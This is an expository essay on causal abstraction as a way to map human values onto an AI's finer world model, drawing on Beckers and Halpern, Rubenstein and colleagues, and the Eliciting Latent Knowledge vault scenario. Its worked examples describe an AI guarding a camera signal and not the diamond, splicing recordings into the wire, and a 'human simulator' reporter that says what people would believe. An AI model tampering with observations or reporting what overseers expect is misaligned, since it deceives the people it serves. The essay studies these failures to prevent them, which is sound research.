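# Which human-level interventions a causal abstraction must respect when human values are transferred to an AI's world model

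## Two causal models, a translation and a list of interventions

A causal abstraction is a relation between a coarse and a fine causal model of the same system. It holds when the two models make matching predictions about what would happen if something in the system were changed. For example, a model of a gas's temperature and pressure is an abstraction of a model of its molecules' motions, and a model of an election by voting blocs can be an abstraction of a model of the individual voters. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several formal definitions over the past decade, and neural network researchers now use them to check whether a network's inner workings match a simple diagram.

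Alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want, also uses causal abstraction. People care about things in their own picture of the world, such as diamonds, trees and other people. An AI that predicts the world far better than they do may use a much finer picture in which none of these is a variable. If the human picture is a causal abstraction of the AI's, a function maps each state in the AI's picture to a state in the human one, and the AI can give each of its own states the value of the corresponding human state.

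The definitions test a pair of models only on a stated list of interventions. A short list lets absurd translations qualify, such as one under which an AI guarding a diamond would really be guarding a video signal, while a long list may rule out every translation. Someone therefore has to choose the interventions, and that choice affects which AI models and translations count as faithful to human values.

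### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, background conditions, and an equation for each variable that determines its value from other variables and the background conditions. The variables are called endogenous and the background conditions exogenous. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022), a review of the competing definitions, treats the background conditions as factors beyond the scope of the model. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, the background conditions determine the value of every variable. This assignment of values is a state of the model.

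Later authors have refined the definition of consistency between causal models in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017), which uses the example of a room with two light bulbs and a window. B₁ and B₂ record whether each bulb is shining, and L records whether there is light in the room. L is 1 if either bulb shines or if a background condition, naturally read as daylight, is present. The bulbs depend only on background conditions.

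An intervention, written X ← x, replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The other variables are then recalculated from their equations. At night, with the second bulb off, B₁ ← 0 makes the room dark. L ← 0 also makes the room dark but doesn't affect the bulbs, because the light depends on the bulbs and not the other way around. Observing is different, since someone who sees that the room is dark can conclude that both bulbs are off. An intervention can set several variables at once, or none, in which case it is called the empty intervention.

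An intervention need not be carried out by a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* entry describes an intervention, in the modern philosophical sense, as a suitably independent causal process with "no essential connection with human action". Still, Rubenstein and colleagues attach a set of allowed interventions to each model, and in their light-bulb example they choose it by what the people in the room can do. Nobody can reach the light switch and there are no curtains, but the bulbs unscrew. The allowed interventions are therefore doing nothing, removing one bulb, removing the other, and removing both. The set excludes B₁ ← 1 and L ← 0.

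Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, are looser about what the set is for. It holds the interventions "that we care about for some reason or other", such as those we control.

### Why values need a translation

In 2020 the alignment researcher John Wentworth named the difficulty about values in *The Pointers Problem*. He models a person as an agent who has a causal model of the world and picks the actions with the highest expected utility. Most variables in such a model are latent, meaning the person infers them and never observes them directly. For example, a person's eyes take in light, from which the person infers that there is a tree. The person's utility depends on the true values of these latent variables, not on the person's estimates of them. Someone who hopes that a friend missing for ten years is living happily wants this to be true, rather than merely to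 believe it, though they may never find out.

Wentworth's main illustration is an AI that shows people pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low when the pictures show mass graves, but normally when the same killing happens and the pictures don't show it. The AI therefore learns that people prefer massacres to go unreported.

An AI could reason with the human's model, in which the human's utility function makes sense, but it would predict badly. If it reasons with its own model instead, the inputs to the utility function are missing. The pointers problem is to find out which functions of which variables in another world-model, if any, correspond to the latent variables in the human's. Some latent variables may have no counterpart. For example, a person may value the happiness of ghosts, which probably don't exist.

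A translation map τ, from states of the AI model to states of the human model, would be a solution. (Here and below, "human model" and "AI model" mean the coarse and the fine causal model, not a person or a neural network.) If the person's utility function is U, the AI gives a state s of its model the value U(τ(s)). The AI then predicts with its own variables and evaluates with the human ones. Zennaro finds that in every definition he reviews, the map on outcomes is a function defined for every fine-level outcome, however unlikely. This is desirable for values, because an AI choosing among unusual plans needs a value for unusual states.

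A translation also discards information, some of which may matter. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, discusses this worry in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Suppose an AI's plan involves tiny machines for which people have no concept. In the translated state, people appear to be in control of their lives, while in the AI's own model the machines are steering events. Christiano expected this to be a severe problem but tentatively changed his mind. He reasons that events people cannot understand are only a problem if they have consequences people can understand, and those consequences survive translation. Even if he is right, his argument relies on τ getting the human-level consequences correct, so it depends on which τ the AI uses.

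### The agreement test

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give a simple example of a translation. A person has a variable for where a diamond is, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". An AI instead has a variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. The translation searches the points until it finds the diamond, then selects the person's value that matches its location. Christiano, Cotra and Xu acknowledge that real AI systems may not contain anything so tidy, but argue that a method that fails in this case is unlikely to succeed in a messier one.

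Comparing two causal models requires translating interventions as well as states. The intervention map ω takes each allowed intervention in the AI model to the human-level intervention it counts as. The AI-level intervention is then an implementation of the human-level one. A human-level intervention can have a great many implementations. For example, every way of moving the diamond to a point outside the vault implements "location ← outside".

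The agreement test then compares two ways of getting from an AI-level intervention to a human-level state. The first is to intervene in the AI model, solve its equations, and translate the resulting state with τ. The second is to use ω to find the matching human-level intervention, apply it in the human model, and take the resulting state. Both must give the same state for every allowed intervention. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), a paper on finding abstractions automatically, still states the requirement in essentially this form.

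In symbols, write M(u, i) for the state of the AI model under background conditions u and intervention i, and H(·, ·) for the same thing in the human model. Let β be a function that turns the AI model's background conditions into the human model's. The test is

τ(M(u, i)) = H(β(u), ω(i)) for every u and every allowed i.

Beckers and Halpern state the requirement this way, for one background condition at a time. Rubenstein and colleagues put a probability distribution over the background conditions and require the two routes to give the same distribution over human-level states.

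Beckers and Halpern give an example with 99 voters and a campaign with two advertisements. The fine model has a variable for each vote, one for each advertisement and one for the total. The coarse model has the two advertisements, the vote totals of three blocs of 33 people, and the winner. τ adds up the votes in each bloc and determines the winner. The only allowed interventions are airing or pulling an advertisement. Each means the same thing at both levels, so ω maps it to itself. One can test the abstraction by airing the first advertisement in the fine model, adding up the resulting votes by bloc, and then airing the same advertisement in the coarse model. The bloc totals and the winner should match.

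Beckers and Halpern remark that it is critical here to leave interventions on individual votes off the list. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes is a valid intervention in the fine model, but it is unclear what it should correspond to in a model that has only bloc totals.

### Coverage and consistency

The test has two requirements, and a translation can meet either one without the other. Coverage requires every allowed human-level intervention to have at least one implementation. Consistency requires every allowed implementation to give the result that the human model predicts.

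Rubenstein and colleagues' definition includes coverage, the requirement that ω reach every allowed human-level intervention. They want the coarse model to be "rooted in reality" if the fine one is. If the fine model's interventions correspond to things one could physically do, coverage guarantees that the coarse model's do too. *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, an online explanation of their paper, says more bluntly that a high-level intervention means something only if it can be physically carried out.

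Rubenstein and colleagues take an example of failed consistency from the earlier literature. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and researchers put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher cholesterol made heart disease more likely, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can produce the same total but push the risk in different directions. "Total ← 240" therefore has many implementations, and a model that contains only the total cannot predict the risk correctly for all of them. Replacing the total with separate variables for LDL and HDL solves the problem.

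The only problem in Wentworth's ghost example is coverage, which was not a problem in the cholesterol example. A believer in ghosts has a variable for whether the ghosts are happy, and "ghosts ← happy" is a legitimate intervention in the believer's model. If nothing in the AI model counts as making ghosts happy, coverage fails. Consistency holds trivially, because the intervention has no implementations that could give a wrong result.

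A modeller can fix either failure by shortening the list. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) describes this as the purpose of the sets of allowed interventions, which let a modeller keep only the interventions that "can actually be abstracted". This is usually harmless for a scientist, who knows which interventions her experiments involve, but less so when an AI is going to act on the result. If the modeller removes the HDL diets from the list, total cholesterol passes as a cause of heart disease, even though the AI can still raise HDL.

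### A diamond, a wire and a screen

A small example makes the effect of the list easy to calculate. It adapts the central scenario of the report by Christiano and colleagues, in which an AI runs a vault's security system and people can watch the diamond only through a camera. The models and numbers below are invented for comparing lists and are much cruder than anything in that report.

The human model has two variables. D is 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 otherwise, and V is 1 if the video shows a diamond and 0 otherwise. D depends on a background condition (whether somebody has left a diamond in the vault), and V = D. The diamond's owners care about the diamond, so U = D.

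The AI model has three variables, each 0 or 1. A is 1 if the diamond's atoms are in the vault, F is 1 if the camera wire carries the signal that a diamond produces, and P is 1 if the screen shows a picture of a diamond. A depends on the same background condition as D. The other equations are F = A and P = F.

Consider three translations. All of them set V = P, since what the video shows is just what is on the screen. They differ over D:

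- the object translation sets D = A;
- the signal translation sets D = F;
- the picture translation sets D = P.

The intervention map ω must be fixed before any test, and here it is based on what people take each action to be. Carrying the diamond in or out is A ← a in the AI model and counts as D ← a in the human model. Painting on the screen is P ← v in the AI model, and tampering with the wire is F ← v. The owners see both as ways of making the video show something, so both count as V ← v in the human model. All three translations are tested against the same ω.

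Now suppose that the owners can only carry the diamond in and out, because the wire runs inside a wall and the screen is behind glass. The list of interventions is then D ← 0, D ← 1 and the empty intervention, implemented respectively by A ← 0, A ← 1 and doing nothing.

On the AI-level route, A ← a sets A to a, and the equations F = A and P = F then set F and P to a, so the state is (a, a, a). The three translations read D off the atoms, the signal and the picture respectively, and each gives D = a and V = a. On the human-level route, D ← a sets D to a, and V = D sets V to a, so the two routes agree. They also agree when nothing is done, by the same argument with the background condition in place of a. Each human-level intervention has an implementation, so coverage holds as well, and all three translations pass.

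The translations would have the AI value different things. The table shows the value U(τ(s)) that each translation gives to five states of the AI model.

| What has happened | A | F | P | Value if D = A | Value if D = F | Value if D = P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in the vault | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone has carried it out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A thief has taken it and left a recording running on the wire | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
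| A thief has taken it and painted a diamond on the screen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The diamond is in the vault and someone has cut the wire | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the diamond produces only the top two rows, where the columns agree. An AI that used the signal translation would see nothing wrong in the third row, and it would splice a recording into the wire if that were easier than guarding the vault. The owners' list of interventions doesn't rule this out because the owners cannot reach the wire, though the AI might well be able to.

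These three are not the only translations that pass the test. With V = P held fixed, a translation must assign D a value in each of the AI model's eight states. The test fixes that value in only two of them, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), so 2⁶ = 64 translations pass, including silly ones such as "D is 1 if at least two of A, F and P are". A further requirement, from Beckers and Halpern, is that τ reach every human-level state. This rules out the picture translation, which never yields a state where the diamond is gone and the video shows one, but the signal translation still passes.

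Christiano and colleagues describe another form of the same ambiguity. They imagine adding a reporter, a component that answers questions, to the vault's AI and training it on cases simple enough for people to know the truth. One possible reporter, the direct translator, answers by mapping the AI's own variables onto the human's. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person who saw the video and the planned actions would believe, and gives that as its answer. The two give identical answers on every training case, but their answers differ when the AI finds a way to tamper with the camera that no person would spot. Christiano's essay on world-model mismatches uses a cat instead of the diamond. The intended map takes a real cat to "real cat" and a hacked video of a cat to "hacked video", while the map that goes through the observations takes both to "real cat".

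The newest result on the vault problem comes from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which proves that no training strategy based on feedback, and dependent only on the AI's behaviour, is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The paper describes an AI and its surroundings with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal model with extra variables for the AI's decisions and its training score. Developers can only score what they can observe, so no arrow runs from the hidden variable to the score. Widening the range of training situations does not avoid this result, because the proof covers any strategy that treats alike all agents that would score perfectly under every possible shift in conditions.

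As far as one can tell, the theorem does not apply to the agreement test, because the test compares the AI model's internal state, after translation, with the whole state of the human model, rather than giving feedback on behaviour. D is part of the human model's state whether or not anybody can see the diamond. The drawback is that whoever runs the test needs access to A, F and P themselves.

### What a longer list can do

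A list that also includes tampering with the wire and painting on the screen would distinguish the three translations. There is a general reason to expect this of longer lists, and the proof takes two lines. Here a list is a set of pairs, each containing an AI-level intervention and the human-level intervention it counts as. Shortening a list means removing pairs, and dropping a human-level intervention when no remaining pair includes it.

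If τ passes on a list J, it also passes on any part I of J. The two routes agree for every pair in J, so they agree for every pair in I, and every human-level intervention that remains in I still has an implementation.

Lengthening the list can therefore only remove candidate translations, provided ω stays fixed. If someone lengthens the list and also changes what an old action counts as under ω, a translation that failed before may pass.

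The list of interventions can be as short as the empty intervention alone. Beckers and Halpern show that such a list tests very little. Any two causal models, however unrelated, can each be given a single background condition that is certain to hold. If τ sends every state of one model to the state that the other is actually in, the translation is always right, because only one answer is ever needed. The same construction works in the opposite direction, so under the definition of Rubenstein and colleagues, each model is an exact transformation of the other.

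Later papers make the same point. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) notes that when few interventions are allowed, the condition has to hold on fewer distributions, so the two models are more weakly connected. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026), which recasts most of the published definitions in a common mathematical language, says that an abstraction is only "as strong as" the set of interventions on which it holds.

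A longer list of interventions can also remove the right translation. If the human model makes a wrong prediction about some intervention on the list, and no other reading of its variables corrects the prediction, the translation a sensible person would have chosen fails along with the bad ones. Adding one human-level intervention that nothing in the AI's world model implements, such as making ghosts happy, removes every candidate. People's models of the world contain many mistakes, so this is a realistic possibility.

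Lorenz and Tull report no consensus on which published notion of abstraction suits which situation, and they don't consider human values, where a bad choice could lead an AI to protect a picture instead of the diamond. Three candidates for the list of interventions are worth taking seriously. The performable list contains the interventions people can carry out, such as unscrewing the bulbs or carrying the diamond. The imaginable list contains those people can describe or picture, whether or not anyone could carry them out. Christiano suggests a possible version of it, which would constrain the translation with changes described in ordinary language, such as "suppose the camera rotated a little bit to the left". The list of all settings contains every combination of values that the human model's variables can take, including combinations nobody has ever thought about.

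## A list chosen by the modeller, and a list derived from the translation

All three candidates assume that somebody writes the list. In Rubenstein and colleagues' definition, the modeller writes a list for each model and decides which human-level intervention each AI-level one corresponds to. Beckers and Halpern argued that this leaves too much to the modeller, and proposed calculating the intervention map ω from the translation map τ. This change affects which translations pass in the vault example, though not always for the better.

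### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues call the human model an *exact transformation* of the AI model if some intervention map ω passes the agreement test on the modeller's lists, covers every listed human-level intervention and preserves order. Intervention i comes before intervention j if j sets all the variables that i sets, to the same values, and possibly sets others too. In the room with two bulbs, removing the first bulb comes before removing both, because someone who has removed the first can remove the second without putting the first back. The map ω preserves order if, whenever i comes before j in the AI model, ω(i) comes before ω(j) in the human model or is the same intervention.

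Without this condition, some absurd maps qualify. Suppose a fine model has variables X₁, X₂ and X₃, where X₃ is X₁ + X₂ plus noise, and a coarse model has a variable Y₁ that stands for the sum X₁ + X₂. Suppose also that the background conditions always make X₂ equal to −X₁. The sum is then always 0 if nobody intervenes, and it varies as X₁ does if somebody sets X₂ to 0. If Y₁ also varies as X₁ does when nobody intervenes on the coarse model, every distribution matches under a map that sends doing nothing in the fine model to Y₁ ← 0, and sends X₂ ← 0 to doing nothing in the coarse model.

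In another example from Rubenstein and colleagues, doing nothing to the X variables counts as doing nothing to the Y variables, and X₁ is always 1 unless someone changes it. Setting X₂ to 0 counts as setting Y₁ to 1, and setting both X₁ and X₂ to 0 counts as setting Y₁ to 0. If an AI set X₂ to 0 and then set X₁ to 0 as well, the human-level description of the second step would contradict the description of the first, because Y₁ can't be 1 and 0 at once.

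Nothing else constrains ω. A suitable map only has to exist, and it need not match what anyone takes the interventions to be.

Whether a transformation is exact therefore depends on the list. In one of Rubenstein and colleagues' examples, the fine model has many inputs and many outputs, and every input has the same total effect on the outputs. The coarse model has only the average input and the average output. The transformation is exact if the modeller lists the interventions that set all the inputs at once, all the outputs at once, or both. Rubenstein and colleagues note that larger lists would break this result and the others they prove.

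*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* adopts a version in which τ must reach every human-level state, just as ω must reach every human-level intervention, but either map may be undefined for some inputs. Allowing τ to be undefined is questionable if it is meant to transfer human values, because a state with no translation is assigned no value.

### Why single votes stay off the list

The example of 99 voters and two advertisements shows what happens when a modeller tries to lengthen a list. The voters are divided into three blocs, which might be older wealthy voters, soccer moms and young singles. Everyone in a bloc has the same chance of voting yes, given which advertisements the campaign airs.

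Suppose that, under some background conditions, airing the first advertisement leads 20 people in the first bloc to vote yes, and that the two models agree on this.

Now let an activist force voter 3, in the first bloc, to vote yes. If voter 3 was going to vote no, the bloc's total rises from 20 to 21. ω has to say what this counts as at the human level, and every answer is wrong somewhere:

- Doing nothing is wrong here, because the coarse model then predicts 20.
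- "First bloc ← 21" is right here, but under other background conditions the rest of the bloc votes differently, or voter 3 was going to vote yes anyway, and the total comes out as something else.

The activist adds one vote if voter 3 was a no. The coarse model has no such intervention because it has no voter 3.

Leaving changes to single votes off the list does little harm if campaigns only air advertisements, but it matters more if somebody can bribe a voter. One vote can change the winner of a close election. The coarse model represents the winner, but the test would not have checked whether the two models agree on who wins after a single vote is changed.

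### Two pairs of models that should not pass

A short list also lets unrelated models satisfy the definition. The extreme case is the pair from the previous section, which satisfies it because the lists contain only the empty intervention. Beckers and Halpern attribute the problem to the human model being able to behave in any way under background conditions that have probability zero. They therefore strengthen the definition to require a *uniform* transformation: for every probability distribution over the AI model's background conditions, there must be a distribution over the human model's that makes the transformation exact.

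The unrelated pair seems to pass this stronger test, although Beckers and Halpern say it is easy to see that it fails. The τ in the example sends every state to the same human-level state, so whatever the distribution over the AI model's background conditions, the human model can again give all its probability to the one background condition that produces that state. Beckers and Halpern's later requirement that τ reach every human-level state does exclude the pair.

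The next example is more interesting because τ is the identity, which leaves every state as it is. X₁ is a switch and X₂ is a lamp. In the first model the switch works the lamp, so X₂ = X₁. In the second the switch has no effect on the lamp. X₁ depends on one background condition and X₂ on another, so X₂ = U₂. The list of interventions for the first model contains X₁ ← 0 and X₁ ← 1. The list for the second contains setting both variables to 0 and setting both to 1.

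Suppose ω maps "switch on" in the wired model to "switch on and lamp on" in the unwired one. Both interventions give (1, 1), the first because the lamp follows the switch and the second because it sets both variables. Likewise, both "off" interventions give (0, 0), and the mapping also works in the opposite direction. Each model is therefore a uniform transformation of the other, although the switch affects the lamp in only one of them.

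Beckers and Halpern attribute the problem to ω. If τ maps every state to itself, ω should map X₁ ← 1 to itself, and then the two models give different results. The lists are also part of the problem, since neither contains the empty intervention. If both did, the unwired model would sometimes yield a switch that is on and a lamp that is off. No listed intervention on the wired model produces that state, so the wired model would no longer be an abstraction of the unwired one.

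### Calculating ω from τ

Beckers and Halpern fix this by deriving ω from τ instead of letting the modeller choose it. The construction has three steps, which are easiest to follow in the vault example. There, the AI model has the variables A (the diamond's atoms are in the vault), F (the wire carries a diamond's signal) and P (the screen shows a diamond), and the object translation sets D = A and V = P.

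1. Take an AI-level intervention X ← x and collect every state of the AI model in which X has the value x. Beckers and Halpern write this set as Rst(x), short for restriction. The other variables take all possible values, whether or not the equations could ever produce them. For A ← 0, the set is (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,0) and (0,1,1).
2. Translate every state in the set with τ. Here D is always 0 and V is 0 or 1, so the translated set is {(0,0), (0,1)}.
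3. Look for a human-level intervention Y ← y whose own restriction set is exactly the translated set. D ← 0 fits, because the human-level states with D = 0 are (0,0) and (0,1). So A ← 0 counts as D ← 0.

In symbols,

ω_τ(X ← x) = Y ← y if τ(Rst(x)) = Rst(y).

At most one human-level intervention can fit a given AI-level intervention. If none does, ω_τ is undefined for that AI-level intervention. John Wentworth's review of the paper, *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, states the condition in words: every AI-level state consistent with the AI-level intervention must translate to a human-level state consistent with the human-level intervention, and every human-level state consistent with the human-level intervention must correspond to at least one AI-level state consistent with the AI-level intervention.

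The human model is then a *τ-abstraction* of the AI model, for given lists of interventions, if three conditions hold. First, τ must map at least one AI-level state to each human-level state. Second, there must be a function β from the AI model's background conditions onto the human model's such that the two routes of the agreement test give the same state when ω_τ is the intervention map. Third, the human-level list must contain exactly the interventions that ω_τ produces from the AI-level list.

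The last condition makes coverage automatic. The appendix to *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives a small example in which the fine model has one variable with four values and the coarse model has two variables with values 0 and 1. Setting the fine variable to 2 counts as setting the coarse pair to (0, 1), and so on. The condition holds there because the paper defines the human-level list as whatever ω_τ yields. But every intervention on that list sets both coarse variables at once, and nothing on the AI side counts as setting just one of them. A list derived this way may be much shorter than the one a person would have chosen.

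Beckers and Halpern give an example to justify the requirement that τ reach every human-level state. They take any model and add a variable that is 1 in every state τ produces. If this variable were 0, all the other equations would change in some arbitrary way. Without the requirement, the enlarged model is a uniform transformation of the original, though it describes a range of possibilities that the original lacks.

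In the voting example, ω_τ determines what the modeller had to decide by hand. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes rules out a total of 0 for the first bloc and leaves every total from 1 to 33 possible. No intervention on the bloc total has that effect, so ω_τ is undefined for it. Setting all 33 votes in the bloc does correspond to setting the bloc total. If 20 of them are yes, it counts as "first bloc ← 20". That intervention has more than 573 million implementations, one for each choice of 20 voters out of 33. Setting the overall total, as a corrupt returning officer might, counts as setting the winner. The derived list is therefore longer than the modeller's, which included only the advertisements.

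ω_τ deals only with interventions that fix variables at values. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) considers those that swap one equation for another, such as training a guard to be more alert without deciding what he does on a given night. Simply generalising Beckers and Halpern's construction is not enough for these. The paper recovers a unique ω only by demanding agreement for all settings of the model's own variables as well as all background conditions.

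### The vault under the derived map

Under ω_τ, what an action counts as at the human level depends on the translation. Suppose we use the signal translation, which sets D = F and V = P, and someone splices a recording of the diamond into the wire, which is F ← 1. The four AI states with F = 1 translate to the two human-level states with D = 1, so tampering with the wire counts as putting the diamond in the vault. Now suppose someone carries the diamond out, which is A ← 0. The signal translation ignores A, and F and P can still take any values, so the AI states with A = 0 translate to all four human-level states, and carrying the diamond out counts as doing nothing.

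| Intervention in the AI model | Object translation: counts as | Agreement | Signal translation: counts as | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Yes | Nothing | Yes |
| A ← a (carry the diamond in or out) | D ← a | Yes | Nothing | No |
| F ← f (tamper with the wire) | Nothing | No | D ← f | Yes |
| P ← p (paint on the screen) | V ← p | Yes | V ← p | Yes |

The picture translation is already out, whatever the list, because it doesn't reach every human-level state.

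Of the two remaining translations, the object translation passes on a list of interventions on A, on P and on both together, but fails if the list also includes the wire alone. The signal translation passes on a list of interventions on F, on P and on both together, but fails if the list also includes the atoms alone. With the empty intervention added, both passing lists give the same human-level list: the empty intervention, every setting of D, every setting of V and every setting of the pair. So someone who sees only the human-level list, however complete, can't tell whether the AI is guarding a diamond or a signal.

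The result is better if the owners state their list in terms of the AI model's variables. Suppose the list contains the interventions they can carry out, which are doing nothing, A ← 0 and A ← 1. In the previous section, 64 translations passed on this list with a hand-made ω. Under ω_τ, only the object translation passes (with V = P held fixed as before). A ← a produces the state (a, a, a), which must translate to D = a and V = a under both background conditions. In the human model, only D ← a, or setting both variables to a, has that result. Setting both is ruled out because fixing A leaves P, and therefore V, free. So A ← a must count as D ← a. This requires every AI state with A = a to translate to D = a, which is the object translation.

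This is a gain from the repair, but the owners have to know that carrying the diamond sets A and not F. They might learn this from the model, or from an understanding of their actions that comes from outside it.

If tampering with the wire is added to the list, the object translation fails too under ω_τ, so nothing passes. The previous section's handmade ω counted tampering as making the video show something. With that ω, the object translation passes on the longer list and the signal translation fails, which is the desired result. ω_τ can't produce this result because it identifies an intervention only by what it fixes directly and ignores what it causes. The wire affects the video but isn't part of what V translates, and the restriction set for F ← 1 includes states in which the wire carries a diamond's signal and the screen is blank.

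The AI model has 27 possible interventions, because each of its three variables can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1. ω_τ is defined for all 27 under either translation. The object translation agrees with the human model on 23 and the signal translation on 21, so neither passes the whole derived list, and counting agreements is a poor way to tell them apart. Strong abstraction, a stricter definition, requires agreement on the whole list.

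Beckers and Halpern give a physical example of the same pattern. Their fine model has an object's velocity, height and mass, and the coarse one has its kinetic and potential energy. Once the mass is fixed, a suitable velocity and height can still produce any pair of energies, so setting the mass counts as doing nothing in the coarse model, although it changes both energies. They remove such interventions from the list and keep only those that set all three variables at once. By the same reasoning, setting a single input in the averages example should count as doing nothing, since the other inputs can still bring the average to any value. Beckers and Halpern say that ω_τ is undefined there, which looks like a slip.

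Removing the mass from the list is harmless in a model of falling objects. In the vault, the same step removes the wire from the list for one translation and the atoms for the other. Once τ is given, only the AI-level list remains to be chosen, so the remark that the list holds the interventions "we care about" matters more than it did. Suppose the list holds the interventions people can perform. If the owners can carry the diamond and do nothing else, the object translation passes and the signal translation fails. If the diamond is bolted to the floor and technicians can reach only the wire and the screen, the signal translation passes and the object translation fails. If the list instead holds what the AI itself could do, which may be everything, both fail.

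Even an uncontroversial translation can cause difficulties. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe one that searches the points of space for the diamond. Suppose it searches them in a fixed order. Moving the diamond abroad sets the old point to "empty" and the new point to "diamond". The restriction set for this intervention also contains states with a second diamond somewhere else, because it includes combinations of values that never occur. If the search visits other points in the vault, in the robber's pack and abroad before it reaches the new point, the translated set contains every location. Moving the diamond then counts as doing nothing, and the agreement test fails. An intervention avoids this only by also fixing the earlier points in the search, or at least those outside the diamond's new location.

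Wentworth's review mentions a physical case where, again, which variables matter depends on their values. His usual example of abstraction was a fluid model as a coarse description of many colliding particles, where the density at a place depends on whichever particles are there. He later commented that this example isn't a τ-abstraction, and that the definition probably applies much more narrowly than he had thought.

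### Whole clusters only

In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Kevin Xia and Elias Bareinboim replace trimming by hand with a rule. They group AI-level variables into clusters, one for each human-level variable, and drop any variable that is in no cluster. The value of each human-level variable depends only on its own cluster. The human-level list then contains every intervention on the human model, and the AI-level list contains exactly the interventions that set whole clusters.

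In Xia and Bareinboim's example about meals, grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein form a cluster, and the human-level variable is calories, computed as 4 × carbohydrate + 9 × fat + 4 × protein. The list includes setting all three nutrients but not setting only carbohydrate to 5, since that leaves the calories undetermined. They prove that each whole-cluster intervention corresponds to exactly one human-level intervention, and that every human-level intervention can be implemented by a whole-cluster intervention. They suggest that if someone finds the resulting list unsuitable, the clusters may need revising.

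The cluster rule is stricter than Beckers and Halpern's definition in one way, because the modeller can no longer leave out an inconvenient setting of a cluster. In Xia and Bareinboim's toy model, high LDL with low HDL gives a 90% chance of heart disease, and low LDL with high HDL gives 10%, though total cholesterol is the same. The modeller can't exclude the HDL diets, so they have to change the translation. LDL minus HDL works in the toy model, because the two cases it combines, both high and both low, carry the same 10% risk.

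Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, regard this strictness as a serious limitation because someone who compresses data usually can't verify that the settings she groups together have the same effects. They relax the requirement by letting one human-level intervention stand for a probability distribution over its implementations.

The rule lists no interventions on variables outside every cluster. In the meal example the restaurant is such a variable, so no listed intervention changes it, although restaurants presumably affect what people eat. Xia and Bareinboim note that ω_τ can have a value for interventions outside their list, but they call such settings "contrived" and consider it safe to omit them because the remaining interventions already cover the human level. However, setting a variable that belongs to no cluster is an ordinary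 case, and it always counts as doing nothing at the human level.

In the vault, deriving the list from the translation lets both translations pass. The object translation has the clusters {A} and {P}, with the wire in neither, and the signal translation has {F} and {P}, with the atoms in neither, so the rule gives each translation a list on which it passes. Both still pass if the missing variable is added to a cluster. If the object translation puts the wire with the screen, the rule allows no intervention that tampers with the wire without also setting the screen. If the signal translation puts the atoms with the wire, the rule allows none that moves the diamond without also setting the wire.

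## Every setting of every human variable

When a modeller derives the list of human-level interventions from the translation, the list can end up including only those the translation can handle. The modeller can prevent this by fixing the list in advance and including every way of setting some or all of the human variables to any of their values.

### Strong and constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern call the human model a strong abstraction of the AI model if it is a τ-abstraction when the lists of allowed interventions are as long as possible. Every human-level intervention must then have at least one implementation under the derived map ω_τ, and the agreement test must succeed for every AI-level intervention that has a human-level counterpart. A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which no two human variables depend on the same AI-level variable, so the AI-level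 variables can be sorted into clusters, as Xia and Bareinboim do.

The voting example that Lorenz and Tull use to illustrate constructive abstraction passes this test because every intervention on the human model has an implementation. Counting the option of leaving a variable alone, there are 3 × 3 × 35 × 35 × 35 × 3 = 1,157,625 interventions on the model's two advertisements, three bloc totals and winner.

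The main attraction of strong abstraction is that nobody has to choose which interventions to include. Beckers and Halpern present it as a relation between the two models themselves. A modeller cannot leave out inconvenient interventions such as the HDL diets, and two people who disagree about which interventions matter will still agree about which translations pass.

The long list is also arguably part of the human model already. A standard causal model determines an outcome for every setting of its variables, including settings nobody will ever bring about. Judea Pearl's framework, which most of this literature uses, assumes that every intervention on a model's variables is well defined. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) identifies this assumption as a distinctive feature of his approach. If a person's model does determine all these outcomes, a translation that matches only some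 of them captures only part of the model. A long list also looks like the cautious choice, since it is hard to know in advance what a capable AI will be able to change.

Even so, strong abstraction leaves any intervention with no human-level counterpart untested, such as forcing voter 3 to vote yes.

It can also be too strict. In the vault, no translation with V = P is a strong abstraction, and the reason is the wire, which the human model leaves out. The proof takes two steps:

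- Suppose someone sets the atoms A and the screen P, and leaves the wire F alone. If D could still be 0 or 1 depending on F, this would count as V ← p, and in the human model D would then depend on the background conditions. But in the AI model F = A, so the result is the same under all background conditions. D therefore can't depend on the wire.
- Now suppose someone sets A and F and leaves P alone. If D had the same value d whatever the screen shows, this would count as D ← d, and the human model would predict V = d. But the screen follows the wire, which can be set either way. D must therefore change with P, for each value of A. Since D is 0 in the state (0, 0, 0) and 1 in (1, 1, 1), it equals P everywhere.

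That is the picture translation, which doesn't reach every human-level state.

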